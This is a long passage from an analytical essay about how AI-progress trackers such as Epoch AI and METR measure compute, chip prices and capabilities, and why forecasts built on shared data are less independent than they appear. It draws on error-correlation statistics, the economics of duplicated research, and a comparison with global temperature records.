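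METR has since obtained much deeper access. For its first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read the models' private reasoning and review evidence the companies had not published. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's announcement, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version. Companies would probably not have shown METR this material without some control over its publication. But because of that control, readers can't tell whether a company held back something important.

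Governments also negotiate access. In August 2024 the US institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI can test models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. These versions refuse fewer requests, so CAISI can measure abilities that trackers using the public interface would not see.

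The public knows little about what CAISI may say after testing a model. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reported that the administration did not disclose the details of the agreements. If CAISI publishes nothing about a model, outsiders can't tell whether it found no problem, found one and kept it secret, or never ran the test. Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on voluntary cooperation, since no British law obliges a company to hand over a model before release. The two institutes can publish results when a company agrees to be tested, as they did in their joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

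### What AI companies have stopped disclosing

Trackers depend most of all on what AI companies publish about their own models, and companies now publish less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the researchers also added new criteria and companies, so part of the fall may come from those changes. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

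Stanford HAI describes the same pattern in Epoch AI's data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, training dataset sizes or training times for several of the largest models. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and released it as open source for four.

Missing data can be mistaken for a trend. In the AI Index, reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but the companies with the largest models have stopped reporting their size. The flat figures therefore don't show that models stopped growing. Missing data also makes comparisons between countries less certain. American models seem to use more training compute than Chinese ones, but Stanford HAI cautions that nobody can fully confirm this for recent years, because the American developers haven't reported their totals.

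Trackers then have to rely on indirect evidence. When Epoch AI can neither count a model's operations nor work from its hardware, it may estimate training compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. These estimates are a sensible way to fill gaps in a table, but using them to study how capability depends on compute is circular, because they were derived from capability. Such a study, like the one by Ho and colleagues, has to leave out models with these estimates.

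When a developer doesn't publish parameter and token counts, separate trackers also become less independent, because they will probably all start from the same press report about how many chips the developer used.

Companies also rarely disclose how many attempts failed when they announce a success. Epoch AI built its Erdős benchmark partly because AI companies had announced solutions to famous problems without giving the number of attempts or the cost. In the benchmark's official run, which cost roughly $20,000, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, it solved 5 at least once, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000. Announcing only the five solutions would have been truthful but would have given people little idea of how often the model succeeds.

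### What the law makes public

Laws now require disclosure of some of the missing information, but most of it goes to officials. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. California's two main disclosure laws took effect in January 2026.

| Law | What developers must disclose | Who receives it | Can trackers see it? |
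|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Parameters, training compute, training time, energy use | AI Office and national authorities, on request | No |
| EU AI Act, notification | That a model has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP | Commission | Only through the Commission's list of models with systemic risk |
| EU AI Act, training summary | Main sources of training data | Public | Yes |
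| California SB 53, safety documents | Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments, from the largest developers | Public | Yes |
| California SB 53, incidents | Serious safety incidents | State Office of Emergency Services | Only in anonymised yearly summaries, from 2027 |
| California AB 2013 | Summary of training data | Public | Yes |

The technical documentation required by the EU AI Act includes almost everything a tracker needs to estimate training compute, including the developer's own figure. Officials who receive it must keep trade secrets confidential, as must anyone else who helps apply the Act. Epoch AI has advised the AI Office, but a tracker that saw the documents during such work couldn't put the numbers in its database.

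The public documents are less useful for measurement. Developers can give the size of their training data in ranges too wide for estimating training compute. SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, but doesn't require them to publish the figure. When a company publishes documents the law requires, trackers learn only that it has trained at least one model above that threshold. Similarly, a place on the Commission's list usually means that a model has passed 10^25 FLOP.

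Both facts give only a lower limit, and trackers had worked it out long before for the leading companies. Trackers will learn more from the laws about smaller developers near the thresholds. The Commission can now ask developers for their own totals for the newest and largest models, while Epoch AI and everyone who uses its data still have to estimate them.

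## Forecasts that depend on the trackers

Forecasters use the trackers' numbers as inputs when they estimate how soon AI will reach some level of ability. They also name a tracker in advance as the *resolution source*, the publication used to judge whether a forecast was right. A mistake or a change of method at one tracker can therefore affect many forecasts.

### Cotra's hardware assumption

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote a report on when *transformative AI* might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. She started from "biological anchors", such as the amount of computation a human brain does. She then forecast when a developer could afford that much:

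effective compute = money spent on the training run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

*Algorithmic efficiency* is how much more a developer gets from each operation than in 2020 because of better training methods. In Cotra's model, transformative AI becomes affordable once effective compute exceeds the amount required to train it.

Cotra assumed that FLOP per dollar would double roughly every 2.5 years around 2025. In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, she put the doubling time from about 2008 to 2018 at three to four years. She expected hardware to improve faster than it had in that decade partly because chip makers still had room to specialise their chips for AI.

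In 2022, Epoch AI found that FP32 speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, and called the result very well in line with Cotra's forecast. But machine-learning researchers didn't commonly use most of the GPUs it measured. Cotra was also forecasting what AI developers would pay, and she counted gains from shorter number formats and better use of memory, which an FP32 trend leaves out.

Cotra considered the hardware forecasts the part of her report "most likely to be knowably mistaken", according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, 2023). She hadn't read the detailed price forecasts written by chip-industry professionals. With her best guesses, the model gave a 46% chance that a developer could afford the computation by 2050. Her own median date for transformative AI was 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

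### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Some questions were close to Cotra's inputs, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of those. In one, they forecast the lowest price, in 2021 US dollars, of 1 GFLOPS (a billion FLOP/s) by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

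The table compares the superforecasters' median answers with Cotra's inputs and with later figures, which come mostly from Epoch AI. The cost of the largest training run comes from Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts. Metaculus has settled one year of its question *What will the most expensive AI training run be* at $178 million.

| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters | Later figures |
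|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 0.7 × 10^18 in 2024 | 1.5 to 4.9 × 10^18 for an H100 |
| Time for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years since 2023; 2.5 since the early 2010s |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | $178 million in one year |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | About 7 months |
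| Time for better algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 9 months |

FLOP per dollar depends on who is buying. An H100 rented at $2.35 an hour performs at most 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar in FP16. Bought for $26,000 and run at full speed for four years, it performs 4.9 × 10^18, not counting the cost of the server and power. The rental figure lies between the two forecasts, and the purchase figure is above both. The forecasts were also of slightly different quantities, because FRI had asked for a chip's retail price at release, while Cotra allowed for the two- to threefold discounts that big companies get.

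Multiplying FLOP per dollar by the cost of the largest run gives the run's size in FLOP. Cotra's inputs imply 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP in 2025. The largest known run that year, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26, so her forecast was nearly eight times too high, unless a developer secretly did a bigger run, which she thought likely. The superforecasters' inputs imply about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024. The largest known runs up to then used between 10^25 and 10^26, so their forecast was roughly right.

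The superforecasters' mistake was in the growth rates. They expected the largest training run of 2050 to cost only about $300 million. Their price and spending forecasts together imply that the compute used in the largest run grows 29% a year, and Cotra's imply 74%. Epoch AI estimates that it actually grows fivefold a year. Both forecasts were averages over decades, and fivefold growth can't last that long, but the superforecasters' spending figure is already hard to defend.

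The participants' written arguments show that old data was part of the problem. Some forecasters used outdated prices and so predicted that the lowest future price would be higher than the price at the time. One argument for forecasting low spending was that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for some years. A current public list of chip prices and training runs would have corrected both errors. Epoch AI had only just announced itself when the tournament began.

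With the superforecasters' median inputs, Cotra's model gives a 20% chance of affordable computation for transformative AI by 2050 instead of 46%, and its median arrival date moves to about 2090. Their forecast of slow growth in spending causes most of the change. The superforecasters themselves expected transformative AI even later, giving it a 3.75% chance by 2070, while the model with their inputs gives about 35%.

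Cotra's big mistake was in forecasting algorithmic progress, not hardware. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, judged that her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. But she had expected algorithms to improve about 1.3-fold a year, mostly based on one paper about image recognition, and the later figure was threefold. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year, against the 3.6-fold she had expected.

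Those later figures came from Epoch AI, and the size of the error depends on which of its figures are used. The 10.7-fold rate assumes that training compute grows 3.6-fold a year. With the fivefold growth on Epoch AI's dashboard, effective compute would have grown 15-fold a year. Cotra's error is in the same direction either way, but no second tracker has numbers that could confirm its size.

### Questions that a tracker settles

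Metaculus has a series of 23 questions, *AI Training and Compute*, on the cost and size of training runs. One is about the "highest estimated computation (in FLOP)" in large runs. Because of the word "estimated", the answer is some outsider's estimate, even if the developer's true total is different.

A forecasting question can also lose the source needed to resolve it. In February 2024 Metaculus opened a question on whether the US government would deem that an AI model had been trained with at least 10^26 FLOP before 2026. Forecasters gave it a 90% chance. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump revoked the executive order that had required developers to report such models. A month later xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The question would have resolved yes if it had named Epoch AI as a second source.

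RAND, an American research institute, has a forecasting question on whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027 (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, 2025). To resolve it, RAND will rely first on the developer's own statement and then on Epoch AI's estimate, even if Epoch AI labels it speculative. If Epoch AI stops publishing estimates, RAND will consult experts or other research groups.

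The remaining risk is that nobody publishes a training compute figure. On the trend since 2020, a training run would have passed 10^27 FLOP around the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's list of findings still includes no run larger than Grok 4's. If developers stay silent and Epoch AI has too little evidence for an estimate, RAND could resolve the question as no even though a model has passed the threshold.

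Epoch AI also makes forecasts that only its own data can readily settle. It extrapolated from its database to forecast about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. The database counts only models whose training compute Epoch AI can estimate, so the count could fall short of the forecast because companies disclosed less.

FRI now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel that surveys 339 experts monthly, alongside superforecasters and members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Open Philanthropy, also Epoch AI's main funder, helped pay for the panel.

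LEAP uses data from several trackers to settle its forecasting questions. Its question on private AI investment uses the AI Index's data, republished by Our World in Data. The median expert expected $260 billion in 2030, up from $130 billion in 2024. Our World in Data warns that the original source doesn't fully disclose what it includes, so forecasters can't know exactly what they are predicting.

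In spring 2026 the panel also forecast the longest METR time horizon at 80% success by the end of the year. The starting value was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). While the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. By August METR had published no results for newer models, so the year-end answer could stay near that value only for lack of new measurements.

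The panel also forecast when a model would reach a time horizon of eight hours at 80% success. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. On the success curve from the earlier example, eight hours at 80% means 32 hours at 50%, and METR calls its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. Its interval for Claude Opus 4.6 at 50% success ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR will need longer tasks to settle the forecast.

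When a forecasting question depends on a small test, luck can settle it. In late 2025 the median expert on the panel expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to reach 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had 15 problems, so the model had solved five. The problems change over time, but the highest score counts, so one easy set would be enough to settle the question.

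### When the source changes its method

Suppose a forecasting site had asked in late 2025 whether Epoch AI's dashboard would show chip performance per dollar growing more than 40% a year, with the question to settle in December 2026. Epoch AI's published rate was then about 30%, so a forecaster who expected steady progress might have put the chance at 5%. In 2026 Epoch AI began to weight chips by what buyers spend on them, and the dashboard now shows 49%. The new method changes the answer from no to yes.

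Forecasting contests often use the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better. The 5% forecast would have scored 0.0025 with the old method and 0.90 with the new one. Someone who knew nothing about chips and said 50% would have scored 0.25 with either method.

To do well, the forecaster would have had to predict Epoch AI's choices too:

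P(yes) = P(same method) × P(yes with the same method) + P(new method) × P(yes with a new method)

If the chance of a new method is 30%, and a new method has a 50% chance of giving more than 40%, then P(yes) = 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 18.5%. About four-fifths of that comes from the possible change of method and the rest from chips.

This problem already affects *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, a market on Manifold, where people bet play money on forecasts. Its main answers are ranges five points wide. In November, weeks before the deadline, Epoch AI changed the index to a Bayesian model. The rules use the latest official scores, but the person who settles the market may adjust them or declare the result ambiguous if the scores' meaning has changed. Traders therefore have to guess what that person will consider a change of meaning.

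One remedy is to tie a forecast to a fixed version of the tracker. For the chip question, this means saving the rule as well as the data, because a file from 2025 has no chips from 2026. With Epoch AI's files, anyone could add the new chips and fit the trend in the old way, and the answer to the chip question would probably be no.

Epoch AI's reported scores will determine the answer to LEAP's forecasting question "What will be the highest percentage accuracy achieved by an AI model on FrontierMath". If Epoch AI changes the problems, other than by adding the hardest tier, FRI will pay for a test on the April 2025 version.

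Epoch AI changed the benchmark in 2026, after a review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. If the old answers to those problems are wrong, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would score only about two-thirds on the April 2025 version, below the median expert forecast of 75% by 2030. Tying a forecast to one version protects forecasters from later changes, but it also keeps all of that version's errors.

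Question writers can also name a fallback source. If Epoch AI's scores are unavailable and a new test is impossible, FRI will ask at least three outside experts to settle the FrontierMath question. For the chip question, Our World in Data's series would be a poor fallback because it uses Epoch AI's chip data.

Where no tracker measures the outcome, LEAP sometimes uses its own panel as the source. For example, it asked panelists what share of them would, in 2030, describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal argued that respondents had probably misread this as a question about how likely each outcome was. The two answers can differ a lot, since someone who is 70% sure that progress will be moderate might still expect 90% of the panel to say so. FRI corrected the wording in its document but maintained that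 its main findings held.

Averaging several sources limits how far any one of them can move the answer. If one of three sources jumps by 19 percentage points, the average moves by about six. For the chip question, the average of Epoch AI's old and new rates is 39.5%, so the answer would be no by half a point. But both rates come from Epoch AI, so this doesn't average across sources. That would require a second group that collected its own prices.

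### Forecasts that share an input

Forecasts from different people can agree because they use the same measurements. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The model keeps Cotra's idea of effective compute but replaces the human brain with METR's time horizon as the reference point. It extrapolates the horizon to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, then projects when a developer will have that much.

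AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists METR's change of test suite in January 2026 among the reasons Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. He shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because the new suite gave a faster trend. He also moved the date because he lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one.

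Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project added two more methods. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers, and the other the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck that they had done so "independently" and took the agreement as some reason for more confidence.

The three methods are not fully independent, because they share one projection of computing power and staff. Each method estimates only how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and the shared projection determines when a developer reaches that amount. The project had not updated this projection since December 2025. If the projected growth is too fast, all three dates will tend to be too early.

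Both new methods also rely on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The revenue method assumes that revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The programming method starts from surveys of Anthropic's staff, which implied that the speed-up was doubling about every two months. The project lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because one model in the survey was above Anthropic's long-term trend on a capabilities index. If Epoch AI revised its recent scores, both methods would need recalculating, and their dates could move closer together or further apart.

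A reader could also mistake two forecasts from different organisations for independent evidence. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put his median date for an Automated Coder in mid-2032. In February 2026 METR published a model by Thomas Kwa in which AI does 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. Kwa had built it as a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model, which took its main data from METR. The two milestones differ, but the forecasts share much of their structure, so their agreement adds little evidence.

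Two models can also share one set of forecasts. FRI put the tournament's forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress into Cotra's model, and *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* does the same with Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*. Epoch's model estimates the computation requirement differently from Cotra's but combines it with the same kinds of trends. If the superforecasters underestimated spending, both models would give dates that are too late.

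Sometimes several forecasts depend on a single publication. In November 2026 METR reported that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic about twofold. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes the new forecasts that the AI Futures Project and the researcher Paul Christiano then published. Because both responded to the same report, their revisions in the same month are weaker evidence of a forming consensus than two independent revisions would be. Part of METR's evidence was Anthropic's progress on a capabilities index, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

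Companies that forecast for profit have a reason to look for other data. The British start-up Mantic gives its forecasting AI paywalled datasets, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Forecasters who rely on free data mostly use Epoch AI and METR.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that several famous forecasts of very rapid progress rest on METR's concept and data. He compares them with OpenAI's published figures on its own staff's use of AI. On real work inside the company, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. OpenAI's tasks are messier than METR's, so the slower growth doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. But OpenAI's figures come from different tasks and different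 people, so they are a more independent check on the forecasts than most forecasts built on METR's chart are on one another.

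## When a second measurement is worth its cost

A second group's measurement is most useful when its errors are unrelated to the first group's. A reader who averages the two results can use a formula to calculate how much of the benefit is lost when the errors are related.

### What averaging gains

Suppose k groups measure the same quantity. Each group's *error* is the gap between its figure and the true value, and the *variance* σ² is the average squared error. The *error correlation* ρ measures how closely two groups' errors track each other, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical).

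The sum of the k errors has a variance of kσ² from the groups taken separately, plus k(k − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ) ÷ k = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ k

The second version splits the variance into ρσ², which stays the same however many groups join, and a part that shrinks as more groups join.

The *standard error*, the square root of the variance, is the typical size of the error. The table shows how much averaging reduces it compared with relying on one group.

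| Number of groups | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 13% | 5% |
| 3 | 42% | 18% | 7% |
| 10 | 68% | 26% | 9% |
| No limit | 100% | 29% | 11% |

At ρ = 0.8, averaging a thousand groups reduces error less than averaging two independent ones. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. In the formula above, that number can't exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is 1.25 groups at ρ = 0.8.

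According to the review *Combining Forecasts* (2020), forecasts are almost always positively correlated, and often highly so.

The idea of averaging forecasts goes back to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger, reprinted as *The Combination of Forecasts* (2001). They thought it unwise to discard the worse of two forecasts of the same event, as people usually do, because it nearly always contains some independent information. It may use data that the other ignores, or assume a different relationship between the same data. They were more cautious about the second case, where a combination doesn't always beat the better forecast.

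Their example used two forecasts of airline passenger numbers, and *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reproduces the figures. The forecasts had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, and their plain average had 150. By the formula, that implies an error correlation of about 0.56, so the second forecast cut the typical error by only about 12%. The same paper then subtracted half of each month's combined error from the next month's, which lowered the mean squared error to 103. Learning from past errors helped more than adding the second forecast. Trackers mostly can't make this correction because the true figures they need stay secret, whereas passenger numbers eventually become known.

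Averaging can also make an estimate worse. The lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* give a general formula for weighting two forecasts whose variances may differ. If the second group's errors are typically twice as large as the first's and ρ is 0.5, the best weight for the second group is zero. Averaging the two equally then gives a typical error about a third larger than the first group's alone.

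Shared raw data raise ρ, because a wrong price in the common file affects every group's result. Collecting new data lowers ρ but takes more work. Suppose a group could reanalyse someone else's data in two months, leaving ρ at 0.8, or collect its own in six and bring ρ down to 0. Reanalysis would cut the variance of the average by 10%, or 5% per month of work, while new collection would cut it by 50%, or about 8% per month. New collection would remain the better use of time as long as it took less than ten months. Real trackers won't reach ρ = 0, though, since every estimate of the chip stock starts from Nvidia's accounts.

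### Finding mistakes

Two groups can also find each other's mistakes, and shared data can make this easier. Shared errors cancel out when one group's figure is subtracted from the other's, so the variance of the difference, 2σ²(1 − ρ), falls as the groups' errors become more correlated.

Suppose each group's typical error is 10%. If the groups are independent, their figures will typically differ by 14%, so a 20% gap would not be surprising. If they share data and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.8, the typical difference is 6%, and a 20% gap almost certainly means that one of them made a mistake in processing the data. But an error in the shared data would affect both figures, so they would still agree.

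The satellite record of air temperature is an example. *Uncertainties in Climate Trends* (Thorne, Parker and colleagues, 2005) describes three groups that start from identical satellite readings and correct them in their own ways. One group first reported warming of 0.24°C per decade. It had left out the effect of the instrument's own temperature, which both other groups had found important. When it included that effect, its trend fell to 0.17°C per decade.

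Agreement is harder to interpret than disagreement. If two figures typically differ by 4%, the groups may be independent and accurate, in which case the average is typically off by about 2%. Or each group may typically be off by 9%, with a correlation of 0.9 between their errors, in which case the average is hardly better than either figure. The published numbers look the same in both cases, so a reader has to know where the data came from to tell them apart.

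Thorne and colleagues, who are climate researchers, distinguish the uncertainty within a chosen method from *structural uncertainty*, which comes from the choice of method. A group usually reports only the first kind, which it can estimate by varying its own settings. Groups that start from scratch may choose radically different methods that look just as sound. Epoch AI's resampled interval for chip price-performance measures the first kind. Thorne and colleagues say at least three independent datasets are needed. That seems right for trackers too, if only because when two groups disagree, a reader can't tell which is the outlier.

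Filtering out surprising values can remove real findings as well as errors. Low ozone readings over Antarctica went unnoticed for several years because software automatically rejected them. Rental indexes that filter out price spikes can miss real changes in the same way, and a second index with a different filter offers some protection.

### Research as practice

The only commenter on Rice's 2019 post proposed another reason for overlap, which is that people do these projects to build their own intuitions, not to find the answer. The commenter strongly expected people to build more intuition by doing research than by reading it, so many people working on AI risk would try such a project themselves, even if they never wrote it up.

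This doesn't explain everyone's motives. AI Impacts offered strangers $20 for a chip that would contradict its result, which suggests it wanted more than practice. But the claim about intuition fits how Epoch AI came across Median Group's errors, and people can easily read a trend for years without noticing how much it depends on the choice of chips. The commenter gave no evidence of how large the effect is, and it could well be small for someone who only reruns another group's code.

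Anyone who wants practice can download Epoch AI's chip database, fit a trend in a few days and learn most of what the exercise teaches, without collecting new data or publishing. It helps to write down an answer before looking at the published one, which could otherwise influence when they stop checking for errors. AI Impacts admitted that it looked for errors only until its results seemed reasonable.

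Publishing a second measurement is justified when it adds something for other people, such as new prices, a different method or a correction to the original. A repeat that uses the same file and gets the same answer is still worth reporting to the tracker, but one sentence is enough. If 20 people privately repeat a calculation and each has a 5% chance of getting an odd result through a slip, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will. If only people with odd results publish, readers will see the mistaken result but none of the results that agree with the original.

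If a new researcher would spend the month on a second measurement for practice anyway, the only extra work is checking it and writing it up.

### What duplication costs

A second measurement takes staff time, but the larger drawback is usually that the staff could have measured something else. Good Science Project, a group that works on research funding, describes an official at America's National Institutes of Health who used this argument against exact replications. The official's reasoning was that no experiment is perfect, so a funder should pay for new work that extends a finding in a new direction.

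A rough calculation supports the official. If people's guesses about an unmeasured quantity are typically wrong by a factor of three, and a first measurement would be wrong by about 15%, that measurement reduces the average squared error on a logarithmic scale from 1.21 to 0.02. A second, independent measurement would reduce it only to 0.01.

That calculation leaves out blunders. A 5% chance that the first measurement is wrong by a factor of two adds 0.024 to the expected squared error. The benefit of catching the blunder is more than twice the benefit of averaging, but the two together are only about a thirty-fifth of the benefit of the first measurement. A second measurement therefore seldom makes sense except for the few quantities that many decisions depend on.

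Jason Mitchell, a psychologist the Good Science Project also cites, objected that a failed replication proves little, since there are many more ways to get an experiment wrong than right. This objection matters less for trackers, because when two of them disagree about a chip's price, they can check the receipt or datasheet if both have published their entries.

The remaining drawback of a second measurement is that it can make a subject look less certain to outsiders. New upper-air temperature datasets, for example, widened the spread of reported trends. *What can we (not?!) say about historical temperature changes from Radiosonde records?* (Thorne, McCarthy and Titchner, 2007) reports that experts could say little more than that all the datasets were "equally likely". This did little to help policymakers, who cared most about the long-run trends on which the datasets disagreed. But the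 uncertainty already existed, and a single dataset would have hidden it.

### Why groups choose the same work

Economists and philosophers have studied duplicated research mostly as a race to a discovery. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists choosing between two methods for finding the structure of a molecule. They may all pick the more promising method, even though the community would do better if some of them tried the other.

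In one version, the chance that a method succeeds with n workers is

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the method's intrinsic promise and k is now how quickly it responds to extra workers. Take 20 chemists, k = 0.2, and methods with a promise of 0.5 and 0.3. If all 20 use the better method, the chance of success is 49%. With 11 on the better method and 9 on the other, it is 70%.

Selfish chemists can end up divided in nearly the same way. Suppose a prize for solving the problem is equally likely to go to anyone using the successful method. The more people use a method, the smaller each one's chance of winning the prize if it works. In this example, 14 chemists settle on one method and 6 on the other, with a 68% chance of success.

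Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer and, to simplify the algebra, that the two methods can't both succeed. Neither assumption suits trackers. Nobody can tell whether a TPU count is right by looking at it, so the two methods are most useful when both produce an estimate and someone compares them. This strengthens the case for dividing workers between the methods. It also means that the last few workers on a method everybody trusts add very little.

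In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) argued that parallel research "need not imply waste", because the outcome of any single project is uncertain. But they found that when the winner takes everything, competition drives rivals towards projects that are too similar.

Suppose one of two firms can switch to a project less like the other's. The switch makes it less likely that both firms succeed or both fail, and more likely that exactly one succeeds. Society gains when one firm succeeds where both would have failed. The firm that switched pays the whole cost, but the success is as likely to be its rival's as its own, so on average it gets only half of the gain.

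Dasgupta and Maskin say that making the same discovery again adds nothing, but in a footnote they exempt independent confirmation as "a different matter altogether". Most of what a second tracker does is independent confirmation.

Scientists get little reward for confirming earlier results. AcaWiki's *Toward a new economics of science*, a summary of a 1994 paper by Partha Dasgupta and Paul David, describes the priority rule, under which the first person to publish a discovery gets the credit. The rule's great advantage, which Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) also stress, is that researchers have to disclose their results to claim them. In technology, firms keep results secret and own them. Open trackers resemble science in this respect, and paid price indexes resemble technology. But Dasgupta and David also thought that the priority rule makes it hard to coordinate work, and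 that central funders might have trouble correcting this.

In *Novelty vs. Replicability*, Romero (2017) replies to Kitcher that the priority rule divides labour well only if the first result is reliable, and that the rule systematically discourages the replication that would show whether it is. A group that rebuilt Epoch AI's training-compute data from scratch and got the same trend would have done useful work, but hardly anyone would cite it. A funder who wants such a check will probably have to pay for it explicitly.

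### The cases compared

The table sets out the main overlaps among the trackers, with one quantity that has no second measurement.

| Case | Same quantity? | Shared inputs | Size of disagreement | What the overlap revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing prices since 1940, two studies | Yes | Mostly Moravec's data | None | Very little |
| GPU price-performance | Partly | Some lists of chips | Doubling in 1.5 to 4.4 years | Errors in Median Group's estimates |
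| On-demand H100 rent, two indexes | In name | Not disclosed | About $1 an hour | Probably different providers |
| H100 rent, mixed index and one-year contracts | No | Some survey data | Flat against a 38% rise | The mixed index missed a shortage |
| World stock of AI chips | Nearly | Nvidia's accounts | A third, then 8% | Different growth rates |
| Servers sent from Malaysia to China | Yes | None | $0.6 billion against $3.8 billion | Probable smuggling |
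| Yearly fall in the price of AI models | Partly | Some of Epoch AI's data | 9- to 900-fold against 5- to 10-fold | Newer models use more tokens |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond | Yes | The questions | 65% against 55% | Undisclosed settings |
| o3 on FrontierMath | No | Some of the problems | 25% against 10% | Different test conditions |
| Acceleration of AI progress in 2024 | No | The AI models tested | 90% against 40% | Both measures sped up |
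| Growth of training compute | Only one group | – | Unknown | Nothing |

Most of the large gaps come from differences in definitions, samples or settings, so clearer labels would explain them without another measurement. Outright mistakes are rarer in the table, but this is partly because people can find them only where the data are open.

The customs records have the least in common with the other sources and added the most new information. Training compute is the gap in the table, since Epoch AI has the only current estimate of its growth. Forecasts and laws depend on training compute. By the reasoning above, a second measurement of it would be worth more than a fifth index of H100 rents.

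### The global temperature records

Climate science has had this kind of overlap for decades. *The Reliability of Global and Hemispheric Surface Temperature Records* (Jones, 2016) compares four groups that keep records of the world's surface temperature. Jones works at the Climatic Research Unit, which helps produce one of these records.

| Record | Treatment of areas without data | Base period | Warming per decade, 1951–2014 | Warming per decade, 1979–2014 |
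|---|---|---|---|---|
| HadCRUT4 (Britain) | Leaves them blank | 1961–90 | 0.110°C | 0.159°C |
| GISS (NASA) | Averages stations over large boxes | 1951–80 | 0.137°C | 0.158°C |
| NCEI (NOAA) | Fills them statistically where reliable | 1901–2000 | 0.130°C | 0.147°C |
| Berkeley Earth | Estimates them from nearby stations | 1951–80 | 0.113°C | 0.165°C |

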